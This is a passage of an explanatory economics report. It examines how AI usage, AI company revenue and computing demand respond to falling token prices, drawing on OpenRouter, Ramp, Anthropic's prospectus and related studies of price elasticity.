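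## How much does AI use grow when AI gets cheaper?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year. At that rate, AI work of a given quality gets a hundred times cheaper in two or three years, a drop that took light a century. Use of AI has grown enormously over the same period, but dividing that growth by the fall in price can give almost any elasticity, because AI has several prices that move in different directions and because much of the growth had other causes. Economists who tried to isolate the effect of price found that use responds much less than the growth figures suggest.

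### Three prices

AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that is often shorter than a word. A job can be expensive even when tokens are cheap, if the model uses enough of them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any company charged for that model, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the quality-adjusted price fell, meaning the cost of reaching a given score.

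The cost of AI fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics, counting only models that improved on earlier ones in score or cost. Across all models, it fell 3.8-fold and 7-fold a year, respectively. On a third benchmark, which tests whether models can fix software faults, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but this estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

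For the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3.2 a year to better algorithms, 1.4 to cheaper chips and 1.2 to competition, which multiply to roughly 5.3. They isolated the effect of competition by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that run the same open model compete, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it.

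The research group Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), gives the same rough range for the fall in cost, 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with 5 million tokens. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI had earlier estimated falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. It now considers those figures poor evidence, partly because they don't account for models that reason at length. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a task at fixed performance falls about 13-fold a year.

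The best model, meanwhile, has become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the top score on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because new models are larger and reason for longer. If the price of inference (running a trained model) falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. Some list prices have risen too. In July 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz.

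The average price customers paid per token hardly moved in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Customers paid around $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million received. Over the same year, the median token came from a steadily better model, whose score on a composite index of benchmarks rose from 0.30 to 0.44. According to a later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter asator (*LLMs werden radikal billiger*), firms use the price falls to buy better AI as well as cheaper AI.

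The price of a model good enough to sort a company's email has collapsed, but a company that always buys the best model may be paying more than before. Researchers estimating how demand responds to price have to specify which of these two prices they mean.

### One model, many sellers

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far of how much AI use grows when prices fall. They collected daily data from OpenRouter on token use, price and speed for each model and each company that runs it. They also had records of which models individual firms used on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use, so its data don't represent AI use in general. Azure probably has more large, established firms, but the elasticities come from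 OpenRouter alone.

To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues needed a price that changed while the product stayed the same. Closed models, which customers can get only from the creator or its partners, were little help because their prices changed in only 0.9 percent of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. Many companies run the same open model and charge different prices for it, so the researchers could test whether a company that cut its price gained use relative to others selling the identical model on the same day.

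In simplified form, their regression is

log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + speed, delay and maximum text length + model and day + model and provider + error,

where a provider is a company that runs the model. The term for model and day absorbs anything that makes a model popular on a particular date, such as a good review. The term for model and provider absorbs lasting differences between sellers, such as reliability. They had 32,539 daily observations and added these controls in stages.

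| What the comparison holds fixed | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The day and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on that day, and each provider's lasting differences | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. The estimated elasticity roughly doubles when the comparison is within a single model. The researchers prefer the last estimate, but its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so they can't be confident that the elasticity is above one.

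Some of that response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from buyers. Customers can choose a provider themselves or leave the choice to the software, which takes price into account. When a provider gets cheaper, the software may send it more requests even if no customer has noticed the change, which would make buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. Other problems could make them look less sensitive than they are. A provider that is losing customers may cut its price to win them back, so the price cut coincides with falling use. A cheap provider may also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully eliminate the influence of demand on price.

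### From one seller to the whole market

The 1.11 elasticity is for individual products, so it includes customers who switched between providers. Demirer and colleagues infer that demand across the whole market is less elastic, probably too inelastic for price cuts to raise total spending in the short run. They call such a rise in spending the Jevons paradox and see only "limited scope" for it.

They inferred the market-level response rather than measuring it. Their preferred regression can't detect that response because it compares providers of the same model on the same day. If every provider halved its price and use of the model doubled overnight, the term for model and day would absorb the doubling and the estimate would stay the same. To make the inference, they assumed that buyers switch between sellers of the same model more readily than between using AI and not using it, which is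 very likely true over days or weeks.

But 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies selling the same model. If developers constantly looked for the best deal, a provider that undercut its rivals should gain far more than 1.1 percent in use for each 1 percent it takes off its price. Many developers evidently stay with the provider they have. Firms have similar habits when choosing models. In the Azure records, about half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest did over 90 percent of their work with one. Estimates based on daily price changes mostly miss the response of buyers who reconsider once a year.

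Demirer and colleagues themselves point out that firms take time to decide whether and how much to use AI, so short-run price changes may have little effect even if years of falling prices lead to much more use. *KI ist anders*, by asator, quotes examples of this delay from the later version of the study. However cheap the model is, a hospital that wants AI diagnosis has to redesign its clinical routines, retrain staff, get regulatory clearance and settle who is liable for mistakes.

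Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published that version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 under the same main title. It uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract covers supply, prices, turnover and differences between models, but does not mention a price elasticity. The working paper called its elasticities "preliminary", and they are best treated that way.

Dubach gives a reason why the short-run elasticity might be close to one. A bank has approved $2 million for AI contract review when the vendor cuts its token prices tenfold. The bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million, because nobody wants to ask for a bigger budget for something that just got cheaper. The elasticity is exactly one until somebody revises the annual budget. Dubach also gives the opposing argument, that developers respond to nearly free inference by designing agents that call a model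 hundreds of times for each task. These scenarios aren't measurements, but they suggest why AI use could respond differently over a month than over several years.

### A lower estimate from New York University

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, estimated an elasticity of about 0.78 from weekly OpenRouter data between August 2025 and February 2026. The data included closed models, whose prices hardly change, so price changes over time within individual models made up only 0.02 percent of the price variation. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked the average price of each group. Changes over time then made up 23 percent of the variation.

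Grouping introduces a new bias, because a group's average price also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within it. Lisk predicts prices from other variables, such as the number of rival products, which should reduce this bias. The estimate also depends on the size of the potential market, which nobody observes. Lisk assumes it is twice OpenRouter's actual use. At 1.5 times actual use, the elasticity becomes 1.10, and at 2.5 times it becomes 1.21. At three times, the model breaks down and buyers appear to want more when the price rises.

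Lisk's 0.78 measures how use responds when one company changes the price of one group of models. Lisk's demand model also implies that if every price on OpenRouter fell by one percent, total use would rise by about 0.1 percent. That is the price coefficient, 0.211, times the share of the potential market that OpenRouter doesn't serve, which is one half. The other two workable market sizes give slightly less. A market-level elasticity of 0.1 would mean that cheaper AI brings in almost no extra use. But Lisk's method removes each week's overall growth before estimating anything, so the 0.1 comes more from the model's assumptions about how buyers choose than from any observed market-wide price cut. The estimate supports the direction of Demirer and colleagues' inference but is too fragile to use in a forecast.

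Lisk did find robust evidence that open and closed models compete in largely separate groups. A change in one product's price affected use of others in the same group about 15 times as much as use of products in the other group. A cheap open model may therefore take little business from expensive closed ones.

### OpenAI's summer discounts

A much larger price cut came when OpenAI discounted two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 27 to August 14, 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, the related model that stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold, so general growth on OpenRouter probably doesn't explain the increases for Terra and Luna.

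During the discounts, on July 30, OpenAI also cut the list price of Terra by 20 percent and that of Luna by 80 percent, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Willison reports that OpenAI credited Sol with finding ways to run its models more efficiently. If Luna's price fell by 80 percent in all, a 13.8-fold rise in use would imply an elasticity of about 1.6. Any temporary discount on top of that would make the total price cut larger and the implied elasticity smaller.

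This figure again measures demand for particular products rather than for AI as a whole. OpenRouter found that OpenAI's discounted models took most of their added share from other AI companies, and Fortune (2026) observed that growth in OpenAI's business sales that summer also seemed to come from increased share. The discounts therefore don't show how much total AI use grows when prices fall. The Cairo experiment came closer to measuring the market-wide response for travel because it tracked trips outside Uber.

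The sale did have some lasting effect, as nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it. OpenRouter (2026) also reports that daily use was even higher after the discounts than during them. But a few very large customers accounted for most of that increase, so it may reflect their plans more than the wider market. Luna's list price was still 80 percent lower at that point, so the continued use doesn't show that buyers had stopped caring about price.

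### Eleven times the tokens

The case for highly elastic demand relies mainly on growth in total AI use. According to figures Dubach collected, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. The total grew 6.7-fold in the second year, which implies about 50-fold growth in the first. Outside developers' use of Google's models rose 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. OpenRouter's volume rose from 0.5 trillion tokens a week to 128 trillion in 20 months, or about 27-fold a year.

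The table shows what happens if one treats the fall in quality-adjusted prices as the cause of all this growth.

| Growth in tokens per year | If prices fall 5-fold | If prices fall 10-fold | If prices fall 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's models for developers (4.6-fold) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| All Google products (6.7-fold) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| OpenRouter (27-fold) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Demand looks either inelastic or very elastic, depending on which figures are used. Using the average price paid would widen that range. That price barely changed on OpenRouter in 2025 while use grew rapidly, so the same calculation would give an enormous elasticity.

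Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, makes this calculation with two sets of figures. The first comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks its customers' spending on AI. Tunguz reports that these customers' token use rose 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. The second comes from OpenRouter, where token use rose 50-fold and spending 21-fold. Tunguz concludes that a 1 percent price cut "drives" 4.3 percent more token use among Ramp's customers and 6.8 percent more on OpenRouter.

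The Ramp figure of 4.3 appears to combine the 11.1-fold growth in tokens with a 43 percent fall in price. But spending grew 4.7-fold, so the average price per token fell by 58 percent (4.7 ÷ 11.1 = 0.42). With that price, the same method gives 2.8.

Even a consistent price series wouldn't show how much of the growth in use came from lower prices. The data give only total growth, which is the growth due to lower prices multiplied by the growth due to everything else. Use also grew because better models made AI useful for work it couldn't do before, more firms started to use it, and agents began to use more tokens on each task. The table shows several ways to split Ramp's 11.1-fold growth between lower prices and everything else, using the 58 percent fall in price.

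| True elasticity | Growth due to price | Growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 1 | 2.4-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 2 | 5.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2.8 | 11.1-fold | none |

All four rows fit the data equally well. Tunguz's method always gives the last row, which is right only if nobody would have used more AI had its price stayed the same. The same method would give an elasticity of 6 for Duranton and Turner's highway data. If the true elasticity is one, the entire 4.7-fold rise in spending came from other causes.

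The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company has changed its prices, as Citadel Securities notes about a similar index of AI spending. YipitData estimates that the average price on OpenRouter fell about 15 percent in the first three months of 2026, and attributes this to a mixture of price cuts, switching and caching, in which customers pay less for text a model has already processed. Ramp's card payment data also leave out many large contracts that firms sign directly with AI companies or through cloud providers.

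In the Ramp and OpenRouter series, tokens grew more than twice as fast as spending, so anyone who forecasts revenue from token counts will overestimate it.

### Do new models enlarge the market?

Better models could explain the growth that price doesn't. But a new model can take its users from older ones, which adds little to total use. Demirer and colleagues compared daily use of several new models and their leading competitors in the 20 days before and after each launch.

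Some model launches have mostly moved customers to a better product. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet then took over from Claude 3.7 in the same way, though many customers kept using the older model. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models dropped steeply as soon as OpenAI's GPT-4o arrived in May 2024.

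By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, added to total use on OpenRouter without visibly reducing use of other models. So did Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest jump came in August 2025 with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model from Elon Musk's xAI. Within a week it accounted for a huge share of OpenRouter's use, while use of its main competitors continued on previous trends, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that it enlarged the market.

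This could be a sign of strong demand for cheap AI. But Grok Code Fast 1 was free in Roo Code, a popular programming app, and developers can use a free model for work they wouldn't pay for. Different uses also need different models. On OpenRouter, programmers choose models close to the best available, while people translating text mostly use much weaker ones. A cheap new model can therefore be used for jobs that people would never have given to an expensive one.

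But some of the new use may have moved to OpenRouter from other services. A developer who drops a subscription elsewhere for a free model on OpenRouter adds to its total without using any more AI. The 20-day comparisons also assume that nothing else affected use at the same time, such as a large customer joining the platform. Apart from Grok Code Fast 1, no major launch was followed by an unusual change in OpenRouter's total use, which kept growing along its existing trend.

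The most expensive models get less use than cheaper ones. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers bought and 11 percent of what they spent on Anthropic's models. Tunguz takes this as evidence that buyers are sensitive to price. It could equally mean that most of their work doesn't need the best model, in which case a lower price would lead them to use that model only a little more.

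## Does new demand raise the revenue of AI companies?

A common way to forecast AI revenue is to add up the wages of everyone whose work AI could do and treat the total as the market. This values AI's work at human wages, although buyers switch to AI largely because it costs less. If AI does the work for a tenth of the wage, every $100 of wages it replaces brings AI companies $10.

*Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market was worth over $30 trillion, which is roughly the GDP of the United States. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysts consider the figure as much marketing as math. Wages are only part of GDP, so the estimate must cover more than American wages. If the whole $30 trillion were wages and AI did the same work at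 a tenth of the price, AI companies would take in $3 trillion, not counting revenue from new demand.

New demand makes up some of the difference. In the tax-return example from the opening section, labor's share of the cost (θ) is 0.6 and AI takes over half of the hours (s = 0.5) at a tenth of the human price (k = 0.1), so a return gets 27 percent cheaper. At an elasticity (ε) of 2, customers buy 88 percent more returns. AI companies earn money on the extra returns too, which lifts their $10 to about $19. In general, their revenue for each dollar of wages originally replaced is

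k × [1 − θs(1 − k)]^(−ε).

| Elasticity | Output (multiple of old level) | AI revenue per $100 of replaced wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | $12 |
| 1 | 1.37 | $14 |
| 2 | 1.88 | $19 |
| 4 | 3.52 | $35 |
| 7.3 | 10 | $100 |

To restore the full $100, people would have to buy ten times as many tax returns after a 27 percent price cut. That takes an elasticity of about 7.3, higher than even Bessen's estimate of 6.77 for cars in 1910.

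The threshold is lower when AI does more of the work, because the service gets much cheaper. If AI did all the work on a tax return, an elasticity of about 3 would be enough. For a service where labor is the only cost and AI does all of it, the threshold is exactly one, because the price falls by the full 90 percent. The forecast is therefore least unrealistic for services such as translation, where labor is most of the cost and AI may be able to do nearly all the work. New demand also helps workers least in these services.

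### Who gets the other $90?

When a firm spends $10 on AI to replace $100 of wages, it saves $90. If the firm has strong competitors, most of that goes to its customers through lower prices. Otherwise the firm keeps it as profit. AI could therefore be worth a great deal to the economy while AI companies earn fairly little.

AI companies can try to get more of the saving by charging for outcomes instead of tokens. A seller might charge for each tax return its system completes or each complaint it resolves, and base the price on what a person would have cost. Dubach argues that AI revenue can justify current investment only if it draws on money that now pays for labor, and that vendors are using outcome pricing to reach that money. The next table applies outcome pricing to the tax-return example, at an elasticity of 2.

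| AI's price for $100 of human work | Output (multiple of old level) | AI revenue per $100 of replaced wages |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.88 | $19 |
| $30 | 1.60 | $48 |
| $60 | 1.29 | $77 |
| $90 | 1.06 | $96 |

In this example, revenue keeps rising as the price of AI approaches the wage. AI is only a small part of what a tax return costs, so a lower AI price barely changes the customer's bill and attracts few extra customers. A seller without rivals would therefore earn most by charging almost the full wage, and there would be very little new demand. The wage forecast requires a high price, so it conflicts with the hope of a large expansion in AI work, which requires a low one.

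The table assumes that firms hand over the same share of work at any price. At $90 many wouldn't hand it over, because they also have to set the system up and check its work. A seller charging $60 would lose the business to a rival that could do the same job for $15. The company that charges per outcome also may not be the one that built the model. If a tax-software firm charges $60 and pays an AI lab $10 for tokens, the lab's revenue is still $10.

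So far, prices look much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to the prospectus, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user who doesn't use Anthropic's AI for coding. For an employee who costs $7,500 a month, $75 is 1 percent of the wage. If AI did a tenth of that employee's work, $75 would be a tenth of the wages for that work.

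AI labs also spend much of their revenue on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still spending more on computing than it earned.

### Sales at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in a year, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

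Most of the revenue comes from businesses that spend at least $100,000 a year. The number of these customers rose from 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, including about 250 that had spent over $10 million in the previous year. The research firm Sacra reports that the customers above $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion over 12 months, or 74 percent of revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. On average, a large customer spent about $2.2 million and a small one about $230.

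Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent. This measure usually compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, so these customers were spending about nine times as much. If the figure covers everyone who was a customer a year earlier, they account for roughly three quarters of current revenue, and newer customers account for the rest.

Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48 to 132 percent after Opus 4.5 made tasks cheaper in November 2025. Tunguz argues that the lower prices raised revenue, and infers a price elasticity of demand well above one. But customers also got a new model, and many were only beginning to use AI agents, so the jump does not show that lower prices were the cause.

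Anthropic says in its prospectus that price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion for the same amount of use, so prices fell by about 3.4 percent while use grew by 52 percent. If the price cuts had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 12. That is far too high to be believable, so most of the growth must have had other causes.

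The real fall in prices was probably larger than 3.4 percent, because the $600 million may not include savings from using fewer tokens per task. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. After a 40 percent cut, customers have to run 67 percent more tasks to return Anthropic's revenue to its previous level.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had expected, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualized revenue projects a short period's sales over a full year. The figures come from anonymous sources quoted in the *Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue.

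OpenAI's sales, which had grown by 50 percent in the previous quarter, stalled because customers stopped raising their spending, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The number of customers wasn't the obstacle. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

Reports partly blame OpenAI's flat revenue on GPT-6.2, which many early testers disliked. Huxiu reports that the model won only 5.9 percent of developers' spending on model access, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, when revenue had already been flat for weeks, so it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had a milder slowdown in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it partly to rivals' better models and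 mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues both grew by about half in the third quarter, so their growth can't have come from each other's customers. Together they took in about $27 billion that quarter, if Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, as Huxiu reports. Some of the increase could still be sales taken from Google or smaller AI companies, just as Uber's discounts took trips from Careem in Cairo. Some could also be money that firms used to spend on ordinary software.

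### Fixed budgets or better models

Sceptics of AI revenue argue that companies buy from fixed budgets. Dubach's bank, which has $2 million for contract review, spends no more after a tenfold price cut. The token elasticities in the previous section, close to one for individual sellers and probably lower for the whole market, suggest that many buyers behave this way in the short run. If budgets stay fixed and prices keep falling, AI companies will do more work for the same money.

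Cheap open models could reduce AI companies' total revenue. In large companies, open-weight models process 19 percent of tokens but account for only 4 percent of spending, according to figures Dubach cites from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. An average token from an open model therefore costs less than a fifth as much as one from a closed model. If open models processed 60 percent of tokens, with prices and total use unchanged, spending would fall by 40 percent. Total use would have to rise by two thirds to offset that drop.

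Optimists draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Companies still put 96 percent of their model spending into closed models, even though open ones have been available for years at a fraction of the price. When a task gets cheap, buyers seem to use the savings to have a better model do something harder. They can also spend more on the same model. Dubach notes that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task on a standard set of benchmarks at its highest effort setting, where it uses about ten times as many tokens as at its lowest. Tunguz compares this to computer processors, where older chips became very cheap while each new generation increased total spending on chips.

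Spending by Anthropic's existing customers is the best evidence against fixed budgets. A company that spends nine times as much as it did a year ago has revised its budget. OpenAI also says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. However, these customers started from very little. Many were probably running trials in 2025, and even a ninefold increase from that level would barely show in a large firm's accounts. Raising a budget from $20,000 to $180,000 is much easier than raising one from $20 million to $180 million, because the larger increase has to come out of something else, such as wages.

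Both accounts can be right about different parts of the market. For work that many models can do, competition pushes prices down, and extra use probably won't make up for it. Sellers can charge more for work that only the newest models can do, which is where most of the spending is, but only until rivals catch up. An AI company whose revenue depends on staying ahead can therefore stop growing even if total demand for AI is still rising. A successful release may not help for long. OpenAI's revenue went flat within weeks of the September launch of GPT-6, a model Huxiu describes as very popular.

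### Paying for the data centers

The demand forecast matters because companies have already committed the money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $560 billion on capital investments in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Dubach. They spent $230 billion of that in the third quarter, almost four times as much as two years earlier.

Suppose the equipment lasts five years. To recover $560 billion, the companies would need $112 billion a year, before covering electricity and staff or making any profit. At $10 of revenue for every $100 of replaced wages, AI would have to replace about $1.1 trillion of wages a year. With the new demand in the tax-return example, replacing $600 billion a year would be enough. These companies also build data centers for ordinary cloud services, advertising and their own products, so AI sales don't have to cover the whole amount. But the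 $560 billion includes only nine months of investment, and the companies are still building.

AI labs have also made long commitments. By early November Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, though Rijo notes that Anthropic will spend the money over about two decades. According to Tully, an earlier version of the prospectus listed $630 billion of computing contracts, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel and would have to pay for even if demand falls short.

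Committing to too little computing capacity in advance can also be expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. This spending and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million operating loss.

Anthropic's short history is a poor guide to its future revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated that the next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued, but at least $193 billion at any of eight growth rates calculated from the prospectus. If revenue were only $82 billion, investors who bought at the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion would earn less over ten years than they would from government bonds, even if Anthropic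 went on to grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. Anthropic later sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it planned at the start of the year, and has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. The day after news that OpenAI's revenue was flat, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell by 12 percent. Nvidia's fell by 8 percent, though its chief executive's testimony to the Senate the day before had also worried investors.

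Lenders are also exposed. The Bank of England warns in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

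The Bank of England puts these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). This figure is not a forecast of losses. The Bank also says that the British financial system has been resilient and that AI investment has supported global growth. But it considers future earnings from that investment uncertain, and investors have repeatedly changed their minds about them.

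Circular financing makes demand harder to judge. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends the money renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales even if the lab's customers haven't bought anything more.

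## Does cheaper AI raise or lower the computing power it uses?

Customers can spend less on AI while using more computing power, or spend more while using less, so a revenue forecast can't settle how many data centers AI needs. The computing power that goes into running AI models is the product of three quantities:

computing power = number of tasks × tokens per task × computation per token.

When AI gets cheaper, people give it more tasks and let it work longer on each one. But computation per token often falls at the same time, and that may be why AI got cheaper.

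### Why the price fell

If the price of a token halves, customers use 1.52 times as many tokens at a constant elasticity of 0.6, and 2.83 times as many at an elasticity of 1.5. The effect on computing power use depends on why the price fell.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Computing power if models need half the computation per token | Computing power if chips got cheaper or sellers cut their margins |
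|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

If AI gets cheaper because models need less computation per token, total computing use rises only when the price elasticity of demand is above one. If it gets cheaper because chips cost less or sellers accept lower profits, each token still takes the same computation, so any increase in demand raises the total.

Actual price cuts combine these causes. The cost of answering graduate-level science questions fell 5.3-fold a year. Better algorithms, the only cause that reduces the computation each answer needs, contributed a factor of about 3.2 to that fall. With that mix, total computing power rises if the elasticity is above about 0.7. It would fall by about 15 percent a year at an elasticity of 0.6 and almost quadruple each year at 1.5.

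Tokens are often only part of the cost of the work, but the calculation treats them as all of it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work in organizations, argues that demand depends on the total cost of a usable evaluation, including the cost of fitting the AI into existing procedures and reviewing its output. If tokens make up a tenth of that total, halving the computation per token makes an evaluation only 5 percent cheaper. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the organization then buys 8 percent more evaluations, and its computing use falls by 46 percent.

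### Why agents use so many tokens

A simple chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent repeats a cycle many times. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent loads its instructions and history, reasons about what to do, uses a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result before planning its next step. The agent may also check and correct its own work. When several agents work together, they use more tokens to share information and settle disagreements.

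If each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history and the agent rereads the whole history each time, it processes 210,000 tokens in 20 steps, though the final history is only 20,000 tokens long. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, but the reread tokens may still appear in usage statistics.

Longer reasoning also uses more tokens per task, but it can reduce total computation. He and colleagues point out that a small model can sometimes match a large one by reasoning for longer. If the small model needs a tenth of the computation per token and writes eight times as many tokens, it uses 20 percent less computing power. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how much computing AI needs.

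Splitting a job among more agents eventually stops being worthwhile. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect companies to hand work to many specialized agents, but only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of agents working on it. They founded a company that builds software for this kind of work, so they stand to benefit if companies do this.

### Do developers design heavier agents when tokens get cheaper?

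Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that lower token prices change how developers build software. In their model, a firm sells a service that runs on AI and chooses how elaborate to make its agents. More reasoning, memory and tool use improve the service with diminishing returns, while token use per unit of service grows steadily. The firm stops when a further improvement would be worth less than the cost of the extra tokens. When tokens are cheaper, the firm builds more elaborate agents and uses more tokens for each unit of service it sells.

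The price elasticity of demand for tokens then has two parts:

token elasticity = elasticity of output + (elasticity of complexity × extra tokens per 1 percent more complexity).

The elasticity of output measures how much more of the service customers buy when tokens get cheaper, and the elasticity of complexity measures how much more complex the firm makes its agents. In Zhang and Zhang's calibration, an advanced agent uses ten times as many tokens as a direct answer, and making it 1 percent more complex takes 0.9 percent more tokens. If the elasticity of output is 0.6, each 1 percent price cut has to raise complexity by at least 0.44 percent for total token use to rise by more than 1 percent.

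Zhang and Zhang's claimed proof that demand is highly elastic "under general conditions" assumes that developers respond strongly enough to push the total elasticity above one, which is the point in dispute. The model shows what researchers would need to measure, but nobody has measured it yet.

Zhang and Zhang also simulated a market in which the price of tokens halves. Firms increased their agents' reasoning depth by 45 percent, memory by 38 percent and tool use by 25 percent, and the elasticity of demand for tokens was 1.42. They call this an arc elasticity, which normally means dividing each change by the average of its starting and ending values. On that definition, token use rose to about 2.8 times its original level and spending rose by 40 percent. If they divided by the starting values instead, token use rose by 71 percent and spending fell by 14 percent. They report that revenue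 rose, which fits the first definition. The result comes from parameters they chose, so it isn't evidence of how real developers behave.

Token use can also grow quickly without a price cut. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The researchers work for the company that makes the models, so price probably matters much less to them than how useful the agents have become.

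### Chips are scarce and rents are rising

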